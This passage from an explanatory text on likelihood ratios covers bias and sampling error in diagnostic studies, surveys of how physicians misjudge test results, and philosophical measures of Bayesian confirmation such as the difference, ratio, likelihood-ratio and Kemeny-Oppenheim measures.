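Sensitivity now appears to be 20/21 (95%) and specificity 182/362 (50%). LR+ falls from 7.4 to 1.9 and LR− from 0.37 to 0.09. A positive result looks like much weaker evidence for cancer than it is, and a negative result looks like strong evidence against cancer.

Among those who had an endoscopy, the probability of cancer is still correct for each result, at 10% after a positive and 0.5% after a negative. Investigators who know that one in ten of the negatives had an endoscopy can therefore multiply the bottom row by ten to recover the original ratios. This works only if doctors chose those people at random. If they chose the ones with worrying symptoms, the row would contain too many cancers.

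Studies often establish the diagnosis in only some of the patients tested. McNeil and Adelstein reported on 650 patients who had liver scans, of whom only 344 also had a biopsy, surgery or an autopsy to establish the diagnosis. Of those 344, 75% had liver disease, compared with an estimated 66% of the whole group. Their figures give an LR+ of 2.4 for the patients whom doctors had selected for further investigation, but this may not hold for the other 306.

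### Sampling error

A ratio from a small study can also be wrong by chance. Suppose *a* of the *n*₁ people with a disease test positive, and *b* of the *n*₂ people without it. The standard error of the natural logarithm of LR+ is approximately

√(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)

For the stool test this is √(1/20 − 1/30 + 1/180 − 1/2,000), or 0.147, which gives a 95% confidence interval for LR+ of 5.5 to 9.9. For the patient who started at 20%, the probability of cancer after a positive test is therefore about 65%, with a range of 58% to 71%. About three quarters of the variance comes from the 30 people with cancer, so adding thousands more healthy people to the study would not narrow the interval much.

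Dividing results into ranges makes the problem worse, because each range contains fewer people. In a study of white blood cell counts in 59 patients with appendicitis and 145 without it, the ratio was 2.8 for counts of 11 to 13 billion per litre but only 1.7 for counts of 13 to 15 billion. A higher count is unlikely to be weaker evidence, and the second ratio has a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 4.4. Above 19 billion there were five patients with appendicitis and none without, so the ratio was infinite. Taken literally, such a count would make appendicitis certain. Merging all the counts above 15 billion gives a more believable ratio of 4.2, but it treats a count of 16 billion the same as one of 25 billion.

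Pooling studies increases the number of patients, but the confidence interval can then give a false sense of precision. Desale and colleagues' interval for LR+, 5.0 to 11.6, describes the average across studies, while the counts in their table give ratios from 1.7 to 22 for individual data sets. They also appear to have entered one study twice. Their table lists samples of 869 and 398 people for two Nigerian studies, but the counts are identical and add up to 398 in both rows.

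## How well physicians use likelihood ratios

Reid, Lane and Feinstein (1998) interviewed 300 practising physicians by telephone and asked whether they used likelihood ratios when ordering or interpreting tests. According to *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?*, a review of 24 studies by Whiting, Davenport and colleagues (2015), fewer than 1% of the physicians said they knew and used likelihood ratios or ROC curves. By comparison, 82% said they used sensitivity and specificity, though only 58% did so when interpreting a result.

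The survey does not show that physicians ignored the strength of evidence, because a doctor can give a strong result more weight than a weak one without calculating anything. But doctors may overstate what they know. In another study in the review, 13 of 50 general practitioners said they understood sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, which is the probability of disease after a positive result. When interviewed, only one of the 13 could define any of these terms. In a French study, 76% of participants could define sensitivity but only 17% could define LR+.

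### Different descriptions of the same test

In *Communicating accuracy of tests to general practitioners* (2002), Steurer, Fischer and colleagues gave 263 Swiss doctors a questionnaire before a lecture on evidence-based medicine. One question was how likely a patient is to have a disease after a positive result, if the disease affects 1% of people and the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. The probability is 16%, but 56% of the doctors who answered chose "nearly 100%" and only 22% chose the correct option, "less than 25%".

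The doctors then read about a 65-year-old woman with abnormal uterine bleeding. She had a 10% chance of cancer of the womb lining before an ultrasound scan, which was positive. One group was told nothing about the scan's accuracy. Another was told that its sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 60%. A third was told that a positive result is twice as frequent in women with this cancer as in women without it. The last two descriptions are equivalent, since 0.8/(1 − 0.6) = 2.

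| Information about the scan | Doctors | Median implied ratio | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 9 | 3.3 to 69 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 92 | 6 | 2.3 to 22 |
| "Twice as frequent" | 79 | 3 | 2.3 to 9 |

A likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability from 10% to 18%, while a ratio of 9 raises it to 50%. Steurer and colleagues concluded that the plain wording worked best, but the difference between the doctors who read it and those who read the sensitivity and specificity could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23).

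Bachmann, Steurer and ter Riet (2003), in *Simple presentation of test accuracy may lead to inflated disease probabilities*, found another problem in the same answers. Of the 79 doctors who read that a positive result was twice as frequent, 25 had doubled their probability instead of their odds. This turns 10% into 20%, close to the correct 18%, so part of the plain wording's success came from this error. The same mistake would turn 40% into 80% instead of 57%.

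In 2005 Puhan and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which 183 physicians saw a test's accuracy as sensitivity and specificity, as a likelihood ratio in words, or as a row of five circles, with more black circles for a stronger result. According to a review by Whiting and colleagues, the ratio in words led to estimates as poor as those from sensitivity and specificity, while the circles led to better ones. Five other studies in the review compared likelihood ratios with sensitivity and specificity. Ratios led to better estimates in three and worse in two.

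*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which pictures also worked best. 8% of estimates were successful when the test's accuracy was given as sensitivity and specificity, 34% when it was given as a likelihood ratio, and 73% when it was shown in a graph.

### The ratios implied by practitioners' estimates

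*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports a survey of 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. About half were residents, doctors still in training. They read short cases and, without looking anything up, estimated the probability of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. The investigators calculated the implied ratios in the same way as the urogram study, then compared them with published evidence, shown here in brackets:

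| Test and disease | Median estimate before the test | Median estimate after a positive result | Implied LR+ | Implied LR− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 4.8 (2.6) | 0.3 (0.3) |
| Mammogram, breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 44 (13–33) | 1.0 (0.05–0.24) |
| Exercise stress test, cardiac ischemia | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 21 (2.0–2.7) | 0.6 (0.5–0.6) |
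| Urine culture, urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 9.0 (9.0) | 0.1 (0.1) |

The investigators attribute most of the overestimation to the practitioners' estimates before the test, and this explanation fits three of the four cases. For pneumonia, the prior odds were about 6 to 12 times too high, but the implied likelihood ratio was less than twice the correct one. The exception is the stress test, for which the prior odds were about 2 to 11 times too high and the implied ratio was 8 to 10 times too high. A practitioner who started at 10% and applied the correct ratio for that test would have reached about 20%, not 70%.

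Practitioners made the opposite error with the negative mammogram. The typical estimate did not change, although the correct ratio would have lowered a probability of 5% to about 1% or less. The apparently perfect figure for a positive urine culture hides wide disagreement, with median ratios of 5.1 for residents and 17 for fully trained doctors. The investigators replaced answers of 100% with 99.9%, and reporting medians limits the influence of these extreme answers.

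*Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia* (Soper and Albin, 2023) used the same method with 133 intensive care physicians at the University of Michigan's hospital. Ventilator-associated pneumonia is a lung infection in patients on breathing machines. Bacterial growth in fluid washed from the lungs has a published likelihood ratio of only 1.4, but the physicians' answers implied 5.7. A new fever on its own has a published ratio of 0.52, which makes it evidence against the infection, but the median physician treated it as neutral.

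The implied ratio was higher than the published one for nine of the ten findings. The exception was bacteria visible under a microscope in the lung fluid, for which the implied ratio was 3.5 and the published ratio was 5.3. Only 26% of the physicians invited took part, and the published ratios came from autopsy studies, whose patients may not resemble most patients in intensive care.

Ataç and colleagues gave similar cases to 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who overestimated the probability of disease before and after every test. Their survey also shows that the correct answer can be uncertain. According to the evidence they used, a positive chest X-ray raises the probability of pneumonia from 5% to 6.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3, which is half the figure in the American survey. The physicians' median estimates rose from 20% to 85%, a ratio of about 23, so they overrated the X-ray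 by either survey's figure. But the 0.04% that Ataç and colleagues give as the correct probability of COVID-19 after a negative test is hard to believe, because the result would have to divide the odds by at least 2,000.

### Why doctors overreacted when students had underreacted

These practitioners often changed their opinions too much, unlike Edwards's students, who usually changed theirs too little. Whiting and colleagues suggest that the results differ because many medical tests provide weak evidence, and even Edwards's students overreacted to the weakest evidence.

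This can explain only a small part of the error. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger evidence. The chest X-ray and the stress test both have ratios above 1.8, so doctors would be expected to underrate them slightly. The bacterial culture has a ratio of 1.4, but the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data predicts that people will treat such evidence as having a ratio of about 1.5, far below the physicians' 5.7.

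A better explanation is that the students knew how strong their evidence was because they knew the proportions in the bags, while the practitioners had to rely on what they remembered about each test. In the Swiss experiment, doctors who learned how accurate the scan was gave lower estimates, which supports this explanation. But their median implied ratios of 6 and 3 were still above the correct value of 2, so they must also have made other mistakes.

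One likely mistake is to confuse P(E|H) with P(H|E). In the poker chip task, this mistake could go unnoticed because the two probabilities can be equal. If the prior odds are even and the bags are 70/30, a mostly blue bag has a 70% chance of producing a blue chip, and after one blue chip there is a 70% chance that the bag is mostly blue.

When a disease is rare, the same confusion leads to a large overestimate. The 2021 survey included a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The probability of disease after a positive result is 2%, but the median answer was 95%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 19,000 instead of the correct 20. Similarly, a practitioner who put the probability of cardiac ischemia at 10% before the test, and then gave the test's sensitivity, say 70%, as the probability after a positive result, would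 imply a ratio of 21 whatever the specificity.

The surveys also asked about one result at a time, so practitioners did not have to combine many pieces of evidence, the difficulty Edwards blamed for conservatism. Some of their answers may not have been real estimates of probability. One participant in the 2021 survey said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine". Doctors often have good reason to give antibiotics when an infection is only moderately likely, and a doctor who has decided to treat may write down 80% to express that decision.

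### Shortcuts and natural frequencies

McGee (2002), in *Simplifying Likelihood Ratios*, blames the neglect of likelihood ratios mainly on the need to convert between probabilities and odds, and offers a rule that avoids the conversion. Ratios of 2, 5 and 10 add about 15, 30 and 45 percentage points to the probability of disease, and ratios of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 subtract the same amounts.

Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of ascites (fluid build-up in the abdomen). Bulging flanks have a likelihood ratio of 2, so the rule gives 55%, close to the correct 57%. The rule works because probability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the odds in the middle of the scale. For priors from 10% to 90%, its answer is within 10 percentage points of the correct one, with an average error of 4 points. Doctors have to treat answers above 100% as 100% and those below 0% as 0%.

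Outside that range the rule can be badly wrong. For a patient with a prior probability of 1.5%, the rule gives a probability of 46.5% after a result with a likelihood ratio of 10, but the correct figure is 13%. McGee replies that at such extremes doctors are usually certain enough to stop testing. This is often true of patients with symptoms, but screening programmes test people who are each unlikely to have the disease, in order to find the few who do.

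Natural frequencies, which are counts of people that preserve how common the disease is, suit these cases better. The bowel cancer example used such counts. Suppose that 1% of women have breast cancer, and that 80% of those women and 10% of the others have a positive mammogram. Expressed as natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 99 of the other 990. A doctor can then see that 8 of the 107 women who test positive, or 7.5%, have cancer.

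Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, gave 48 German physicians four such problems. The physicians were right in 10% of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46% when it was given as natural frequencies. In a later trial that Whiting and colleagues describe, adding a picture helped even more than switching to natural frequencies. The share of correct estimates was 23% with probabilities alone, 48% with natural frequencies alone, 68% with probabilities and a picture, and 73% with natural frequencies and a picture.

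A set of natural frequencies applies to only one prior, so a second test requires new counts. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) tested whether odds and likelihood ratios work better in that situation. Each of 167 medical students and 162 psychology students tried both formats. In the odds format, the odds of infection began at 10 to 990, and a positive test multiplied them by 8, giving 80 to 990. A second positive test raised them to 640 to 990, or a probability of about 39%, assuming that the tests were conditionally independent.

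After one positive test, 36.2% of the students answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. After two, 4.9% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds. The likelihood ratio therefore had an advantage with two tests, where its simple multiplication matters most, but about nine in ten students using odds still got the answer wrong.

### Training doctors and students

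Training can raise scores on problems like these much further. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training*, randomly assigned 231 Korean medical students to one of two 15-minute videos. One video explained how to draw a tree of natural frequencies, and the other how to put probabilities into a formula. Before the training, the students answered 69% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Immediately afterwards, the tree group scored 87% and the formula group 86%. A month later the scores were 72% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among students who had never studied the subject, the tree group scored 75% after a month and the formula group 59%, but the investigators chose to examine this subgroup only after planning the trial.

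Morgan, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *Game-based learning to improve diagnostic accuracy*, studied 90 practising clinicians, residents and students. Those who learned from an online game that used natural frequencies scored 59 out of 100 on written cases, against 38 for those who used standard teaching materials. Among those who played the game, practising clinicians scored 48 and residents 68, though this difference could be due to chance. By three months, the game's advantage over standard materials was no longer statistically significant.

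### From estimates to treatment

None of these studies followed patients to see whether better estimates improved their care, but the 2021 survey asked practitioners what they would do. After a positive urine culture, 71% would prescribe antibiotics for a man whose probability of infection was at most 8.3%. For cardiac ischemia, 78% would treat a woman whose probability of having it was at most 11%. These answers suggest that overestimates lead to unnecessary treatment, but the estimates may not have caused the decisions. Even after a negative chest X-ray, 73% would give antibiotics for pneumonia.

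As Steurer and colleagues point out, some overestimates would also not change what the doctor does. For example, a positive mammogram calls for further investigation whether the probability of cancer is 5% or 50%.

*Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, a web-based randomized trial, examined both doctors' probability estimates and their treatment decisions. Doctors who saw natural frequencies or a graph for converting pre-test to post-test probabilities were more likely to calculate the correct probability than those who saw ordinary accuracy figures or Fagan's nomogram. They were also more likely to choose active treatment over a biopsy or no treatment, which the investigators attribute to their better calculations. Correcting doctors' estimates can therefore lead to more treatment as well as less. The patient was hypothetical, so the trial could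 not measure whether the extra treatment helped.

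## Measures of confirmation and where they disagree

Thornbury, Fryback and Edwards had to compare a doctor whose estimate rises from 50% to 84% with one whose estimate rises from 95% to 99%. Philosophers of science face a more general form of this problem when they ask how much a piece of evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, which might be a diagnosis, a guess about a die or a theory of gravity. The likelihood ratio is one of several measures of confirmation, and the others can rank the same pieces of evidence differently.

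### Firmness and increase in firmness

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap noticed that "to confirm" is ambiguous. It can mean making a hypothesis firm, so that P(H|E) is high, or making it firmer, so that P(H|E) is higher than P(H). Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, trace the terms *firmness* and *increase in firmness* to Carnap. Carnap thought that people more often mean "making firmer" (quoted in Mayo, 2013, *Bayesian Confirmation Philosophy and the Tacking Paradox (iv)*).

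Mayo also repeats Karl Popper's example of a die throw in which we learn only that the number is even. The probability of a six rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and the probability of some other number falls from 5/6 to 2/3. The evidence makes "six" firmer, yet "not a six" is still twice as probable. Joe's positive heroin test likewise made the hypothesis that he was a user firmer without making it highly probable.

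Firmness is a poor guide to what a piece of evidence contributes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) describes a psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as evidence that the father is guilty, and would also treat the child's failure to report any as evidence that he is guilty. Suppose the probability of guilt is 90% before anyone asks the child, 95% if the child reports abuse and 80% if the child does not. Guilt is probable either way, so by the standard of firmness both answers confirm it. But the prior probability is always a weighted average of the two possible posteriors:

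P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not-E) × P(H|not-E)

If one answer raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it, so the psychiatrist cannot consistently count both as evidence of guilt in the sense of raising its probability.

Evidence can also raise the probability of several incompatible hypotheses at once. If antibiotics fail to cure an infection, several viral diagnoses each become more probable, although at most one of them can have a probability above 50%.

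Terminology still varies. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, uses "degree of confirmation" for the posterior probability itself, but the dispute over measures is about increase in firmness.

### Four measures

Climenhaga (2013) lists four measures as probably the most prominent:

- The *difference measure*, d = P(H|E) − P(H), is the number of percentage points by which the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis. Carnap proposed it.
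- The *ratio measure*, r = P(H|E) / P(H), is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced it in 1921, and Peter Milne defended it in 1996.
- The *likelihood ratio measure*, l = P(E|H) / P(E|not-H), is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. I. J. Good used its logarithm, the weight of evidence, and Alexander Pruss is among its recent defenders.
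- The *alternative difference measure*, s = P(H|E) − P(H|not-E), compares the probability of the hypothesis if the evidence is true with its probability if the evidence is false. Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, and James Joyce have given it qualified support.

Philosophers usually take the logarithm of r and l, so that neutral evidence scores 0, as it does with d and s. This does not change which of two pieces of evidence is stronger by either measure.

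All four measures agree on whether E confirms H, provided that neither E nor H has a probability of 0 or 1. If P(H|E) is greater than P(H), then d is above 0 and r is above 1 by definition. The odds of H rise whenever its probability does, so l is also above 1. P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E), so if it is below P(H|E), it must be above P(H|not-E), which makes s positive. The same argument holds with the inequalities reversed when E lowers the probability of H.

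Christensen proposed s because the other measures undervalue evidence people already accept. Suppose a walker finds what look like deer droppings. The walker would put the probability that deer live in the wood at 90% if the droppings came from a deer, and at 10% if they did not. When the walker is 50% sure that the droppings came from a deer, the probability that deer live in the wood is 50%, and d is 0.40. When the walker is 99% sure, that probability is already 89.2%, and d is only 0.008. The droppings are still the walker's main reason for believing that deer live there, and s is 0.80 in both cases.

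### Three changes of opinion

Suppose evidence raises the probability of one hypothesis from 1% to 10% (case A), of another from 50% to 90% (case B), and of a third from 90% to 99% (case C).

| Case | Before | After | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 0.09 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 1.8 | 9 |
| C | 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11 |

The measure d ranks the evidence in case B far above that in A and C, which tie, while r ranks A first, B second and C third, and l ranks A and C joint first, with B slightly behind.

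The ratio measure gives C a low score because a probability of 90% cannot rise by a factor of more than 1.11, even if the evidence proves the hypothesis. The likelihood ratio has no such ceiling. It gives A and C the same score because they are mirror images. In A the probability that the hypothesis is true rises from 1% to 10%, and in C the probability that it is false falls from 10% to 1%.

The table has no column for s because the probabilities before and after the evidence do not determine it. It also depends on how probable the evidence was. From the weighted average above,

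s = d / (1 − P(E))

Suppose the evidence had a probability of 50% in case B and 90% in case C. Then s is 0.80 for B and 0.90 for C, so C ranks above B on s, although d is more than four times as large for B.

Two measures are *ordinally equivalent* if they always agree on which of two pieces of evidence confirms its hypothesis more strongly, or that they tie. For example, l is ordinally equivalent to its logarithm, in the same way that Celsius and Fahrenheit agree on which of two days is hotter. Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez (2007), in *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support*, collected eight measures from the literature, no two of them ordinally equivalent. They found four cases that the eight measures rank in eight different orders. Here are the scores for d, r, l and s:

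| Case | Before | After | Probability of the evidence | d | r | l | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 32% | 3% | 0.30 | 16 | 23 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 15% | 48% | 1% | 0.33 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 65% | 0.25 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 70% | 98% | 52% | 0.28 | 1.4 | 21 | 0.58 |

Case 2 ranks first by d, case 1 by both r and l, and case 3 by s. Case 4 ranks last by r but nearly first by l.

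Crupi and colleagues also proposed their own measure, Z. For evidence that confirms a hypothesis, Z is the share of the doubt that the evidence removes. In case A the doubt falls from 99% to 90%, so Z is 0.09. Z is 0.80 in case B and 0.90 in case C, so it ranks the three cases in the opposite order to r.

### Intuitions about strength

Intuition does not immediately settle which order is right. Christensen compares evidence that raises a probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred with evidence that raises it from 26% to 27%. The first seems far stronger, but d is 0.01 for both. On the other hand, evidence that raises a probability from 0.01% to 0.1% seems much weaker than evidence that raises it from 10% to 90%, but r is 10 for the first and 9 for the second. The likelihood ratio ranks both pairs as intuition does.

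Christensen doubts that such conflicts need a formal solution, and compares evidential support with financial support. One could measure an interest group's support for a political candidate by the dollars it gives, by its share of the candidate's funds, or by how badly the candidate would do without its money. A large donor might matter little to a candidate with plenty of other money. None of these is the single correct measure of financial support, and the question "How much does E support H?" may be just as indefinite.

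Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, give an example in which two measures clearly measure different things. Ellen is a randomly chosen resident of a town with 990 Baptists, 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists. The hypothesis that she is not a Buddhist has a prior probability of 99.2%. Learning that she is a Baptist would make the hypothesis certain, and so would learning that she is a Catholic, so the two facts are equally strong evidence by d, r and l.

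The measure s gives very different values for "Baptist" and "Catholic". If Ellen is not a Baptist, she is one of 2 Catholics and 8 Buddhists, so the probability that she is not a Buddhist is only 20%, and s is 0.80 for "Baptist". If she is not a Catholic, that probability is still about 99.2%, so s is 0.008 for "Catholic". The high initial confidence that Ellen is not a Buddhist depends heavily on the chance that she is a Baptist and hardly at all on the chance that she is a Catholic. Joyce concludes that the measures capture complementary rather than competing notions of support.

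This account convincingly explains how s differs from the other three measures. It is less helpful for distinguishing d, r and l from one another, because all three compare the probability of the hypothesis before and after the evidence. Someone who wants to know in which of two cases the evidence is stronger still has to choose among those three.

### Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure

Some measures look different from the likelihood ratio but always rank evidence in the same order. John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim (1952), in *Degree of Factual Support*, wanted a precise version of the intuitive idea that known facts support a hypothesis to some degree. They set out requirements that any such measure should meet and derived this one:

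k = [P(E|H) − P(E|not-H)] / [P(E|H) + P(E|not-H)]

Dividing the top and the bottom by P(E|not-H) turns the first term of each into l and the second into 1, which gives

k = (l − 1) / (l + 1)

This equals 1 − 2/(l + 1). As l grows, the amount subtracted shrinks, so k rises whenever l does, and the two measures are ordinally equivalent. The value of k is −1 when the evidence rules the hypothesis out (l = 0), is 0 when the evidence is neutral (l = 1), and approaches 1 as l grows without limit.

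In the stool test example, the positive result has an l of 7.4 and a k of 0.76, and the negative result has a k of −0.46. Replacing the hypothesis with its negation changes l to 1/l and reverses the sign of k, so the positive result has a k of −0.76 for the hypothesis that the patient does not have cancer.

Kemeny and Oppenheim's scale runs from −1 to 1, which would have been useful in the studies of X-rays because a single answer of 100% could not have made the average infinite. On this scale, a doctor who goes from 95% to 99% scores 0.68, one who goes to 99.9% scores 0.96, and one who goes to 100% scores 1.

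The disadvantage is that the scores no longer add. Two conditionally independent findings with likelihood ratios of 5 each have a k of 0.67, but their combined ratio of 25 gives a k of 0.92, not the sum of 1.33. The scale also puts strong pieces of evidence close together. Ratios of 100 and 1,000 have k values of 0.98 and 0.998, whereas their weights of evidence are 20 and 30 decibans.

### Measure sensitivity

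Fitelson (1999) pointed out in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity* that many philosophical arguments about degrees of confirmation are valid on some measures and invalid on others. Such an argument is missing a premise unless its author defends a measure on which it is valid.

One example is the problem of irrelevant conjunction. Let H be the hypothesis that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by the amount that general relativity predicts, and let E be astronomical data that confirm it. Let J be an unrelated claim, which in Mayo's version is that the radioactivity of water released from the Fukushima nuclear plant is within acceptable limits. Adding J to H makes no difference to how well H predicts the data, so P(E|H and J) = P(E|H). E then also confirms the conjunction "H and J", which seems wrong because the data have nothing to do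 with the water.

A common reply is that E does confirm the conjunction, but less than it confirms H alone. To test this, suppose that E raises the probability of H from 50% to 90%, as in case B, and that E had a prior probability of 50%. J also has a probability of 50% and is independent of both H and E.

| | H alone | H and J |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the data | 50% | 25% |
| Probability after the data | 90% | 45% |
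| d | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| r | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| l | 9 | 2.5 |
| s | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The reply works for d, l and s but fails for r. By Bayes' theorem, r equals P(E|H) / P(E), and adding J to H doesn't change either term, so the conjunction gets the same score as H, however absurd J is.

The likelihood ratio falls because the negation of the conjunction differs from the negation of H. "Not both H and J" includes the case where relativity is right about starlight and only the claim about the water is false. The data are as probable in that case as they are if both claims are true, so P(E|not both H and J) is about 37%, compared with 10% for P(E|not-H).

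A stronger version of the reply is that adding J reduces the support in proportion to J's probability, so that a claim with a probability of 50% cuts it in half. This holds for even fewer measures: it is true of d and s but not of l or its logarithm. In decibans, the support falls by more than half, from 9.5 to 3.9.

Mayo does not think the reply solves the problem even on the measures where it works, because the data still confirm a conjunction that includes a claim about radioactive water. But the probability of J stays at 50%, and the conjunction becomes more probable only because H does. The result seems alarming if we assume that whatever confirms a conjunction also confirms each part of it. That assumption holds for firmness, since a conjunction can never be more probable than any of its parts, but not for increase in firmness.

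The choice of measure affects the ravens paradox in another way. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". If a black raven confirms the first statement, a white shoe seems to confirm the second, and therefore the first as well. Many philosophers reply that the shoe does confirm that all ravens are black, but only very slightly.

In an imaginary world of a million objects, 1,000 are ravens and 900,000 are not black. Either all the ravens are black or only half are, with equal probability. Someone picks an object at random. A black raven is twice as probable if all ravens are black, so picking one raises the probability that they all are from 50% to 67%. An object that is neither black nor a raven has a likelihood ratio of 900,000/899,500, or about 1.0006, and raises the probability to only 50.01%.

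To conclude that the black raven confirms the hypothesis more, we need the principle that the evidence leading to the higher posterior probability is stronger. For a single hypothesis with a fixed prior, d, r and l all satisfy this principle. Ellen's town shows that s does not, because "Baptist" and "Catholic" lead to the same posterior probability but have very different values of s. In the world of a million objects, s also ranks the raven above the shoe, at 0.17 against 0.001, but this ranking does not follow from the posterior probabilities alone.

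The reply also depends on assumptions about the world. Hájek and Joyce cite Good's example of a flock of 1,000 birds that contains either 10 ravens, all black, or 950 ravens, 949 of them black. If a randomly chosen bird is a black raven, the likelihood ratio for "all ravens are black" is 10/949, or about 0.01. A black raven from that flock is strong evidence that not all ravens are black, whichever measure one uses.

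An author can deal with measure sensitivity by defending one measure or by using only results that hold on every reasonable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy combines these approaches by setting r aside, reporting some consensus that the objections to it are compelling, and then using only results that hold for d, l and Z alike.

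## Arguments for and against the likelihood ratio as the measure of confirmation

The measures d, r, l, s and Z each fit some intuitions about the strength of evidence and conflict with others. Philosophers usually choose between them by listing conditions that a good measure should meet and proving that only one measure meets them all. The proofs are rarely in doubt, so disputes focus on the conditions. In most of these arguments, the result depends almost entirely on one condition.

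### How evidence should combine

Karl Popper set conditions for a measure of what he called corroboration, and in 1960 Good showed that the likelihood ratio satisfies them. Heckerman (1988), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, found Popper's conditions somewhat unintuitive and proposed others. At the time, researchers were writing programs for medical diagnosis and mineral exploration that used numbers to represent how much a finding should change belief in a hypothesis, and Heckerman wanted to know what such numbers could be. He modelled his argument on a 1946 proof by the physicist R. T. Cox that any measure of belief with a few natural properties must be a probability or a transformation of one.

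Heckerman's argument has four main premises:

1. The prior belief in a hypothesis and the strength of the evidence together determine the posterior belief.
2. Logically equivalent descriptions of the evidence have the same strength.
3. The strength of two findings together depends only on the strength of the first and the strength that the second has once we know the first.
4. If two findings are conditionally independent given H and given not-H, the second has the same strength whether or not we know the first.

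The conclusion is that the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, or a quantity that always rises and falls with it.

Heckerman's proof begins with three findings. Combining the first two and then adding the third must give the same total as combining the first with the result of combining the other two, because the evidence is the same either way. By a known theorem, any continuous and increasing rule with this property amounts to addition on some scale. Heckerman then shows that the strength of evidence must equal the posterior belief minus the prior belief, on some scale.

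The first three premises do not determine which scale. If it is probability, the difference is d. If it is the logarithm of probability, the difference is log r, and if it is the logarithm of the odds, the difference is log l. The fourth premise selects the last of these. Suppose the patient who started with a 20% chance of bowel cancer has two positive stool tests, conditionally independent and equally accurate:

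| | Before | After | d | r | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First positive test | 20% | 65% | 0.45 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Second positive test | 65% | 93% | 0.28 | 1.4 | 7.4 |

According to d and r, the second result is weaker evidence than the first, even though it comes from an equally good test and repeats nothing in the first result. Fitelson (2001), partly inspired by Peirce, also approached the choice of measure through independent evidence in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*.

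A defender of d can reply that the second test accomplished less, because cancer was already probable and the doctor had less left to learn. The fourth premise assumes that the strength of a result should not depend on the patient's prior probability of cancer. That is a reasonable requirement for describing the test, but d and l differ mainly on this point, so the premise will not persuade someone who measures strength by how much a probability changes.

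A defender of r could propose a different condition, that the two findings are independent both given H and in the population as a whole. The value of r for the second finding then stays the same. But two informative tests that meet Heckerman's condition are always correlated in the population, as the repeated stool tests were. The defender's condition therefore does not apply to two separate tests for one disease, which is where doctors most need a rule for combining evidence.

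Heckerman hoped that a critic of the approach could use the list of premises to identify which one was wrong. He did not claim to have shown that no other measure is possible.

Even if all four premises are true, they establish only how to rank evidence, and l, log l and Kemeny and Oppenheim's k all produce the same ranking. *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity* also requires a measure to be an interval scale, like Celsius, on which equal differences represent equal amounts, and argues that only log l qualifies. The two stool tests show why this requirement is appealing. Each test adds 8.7 decibans to log l, whereas the first raises k from 0 to 0.76 and the second raises it only to 0.96. But someone who just wants to know which of two findings is stronger doesn't need an interval scale.

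### The seven of spades

In *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, Eells and Fitelson (2002) tested the measures with a card drawn at random from a standard pack. The hypothesis is that the card is black, and the evidence is that it is the seven of spades.

Learning that a card drawn from a standard deck is the seven of spades proves that it is black, whereas learning that it is not the seven of spades lowers the probability of black only from 50% to 49%. A measure of confirmation should therefore not treat these two findings as equal and opposite. It also should not treat support as equal from evidence to hypothesis and from hypothesis to evidence. The seven of spades makes black certain, but learning that a card is black raises the probability that it is the seven of spades only from 1/52 to 1/26.

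Eells and Fitelson think that one symmetry should hold: evidence should support a hypothesis exactly as strongly as it counts against the negation of that hypothesis. The seven of spades should support black as strongly as it opposes red. Here are the scores, with neutral evidence at 0 for d and s and at 1 for r and l:

| | d | r | l | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven of spades" as evidence for black | 0.50 | 2 | infinite | 0.51 |
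| "Not the seven of spades" as evidence for black | −0.01 | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.51 |
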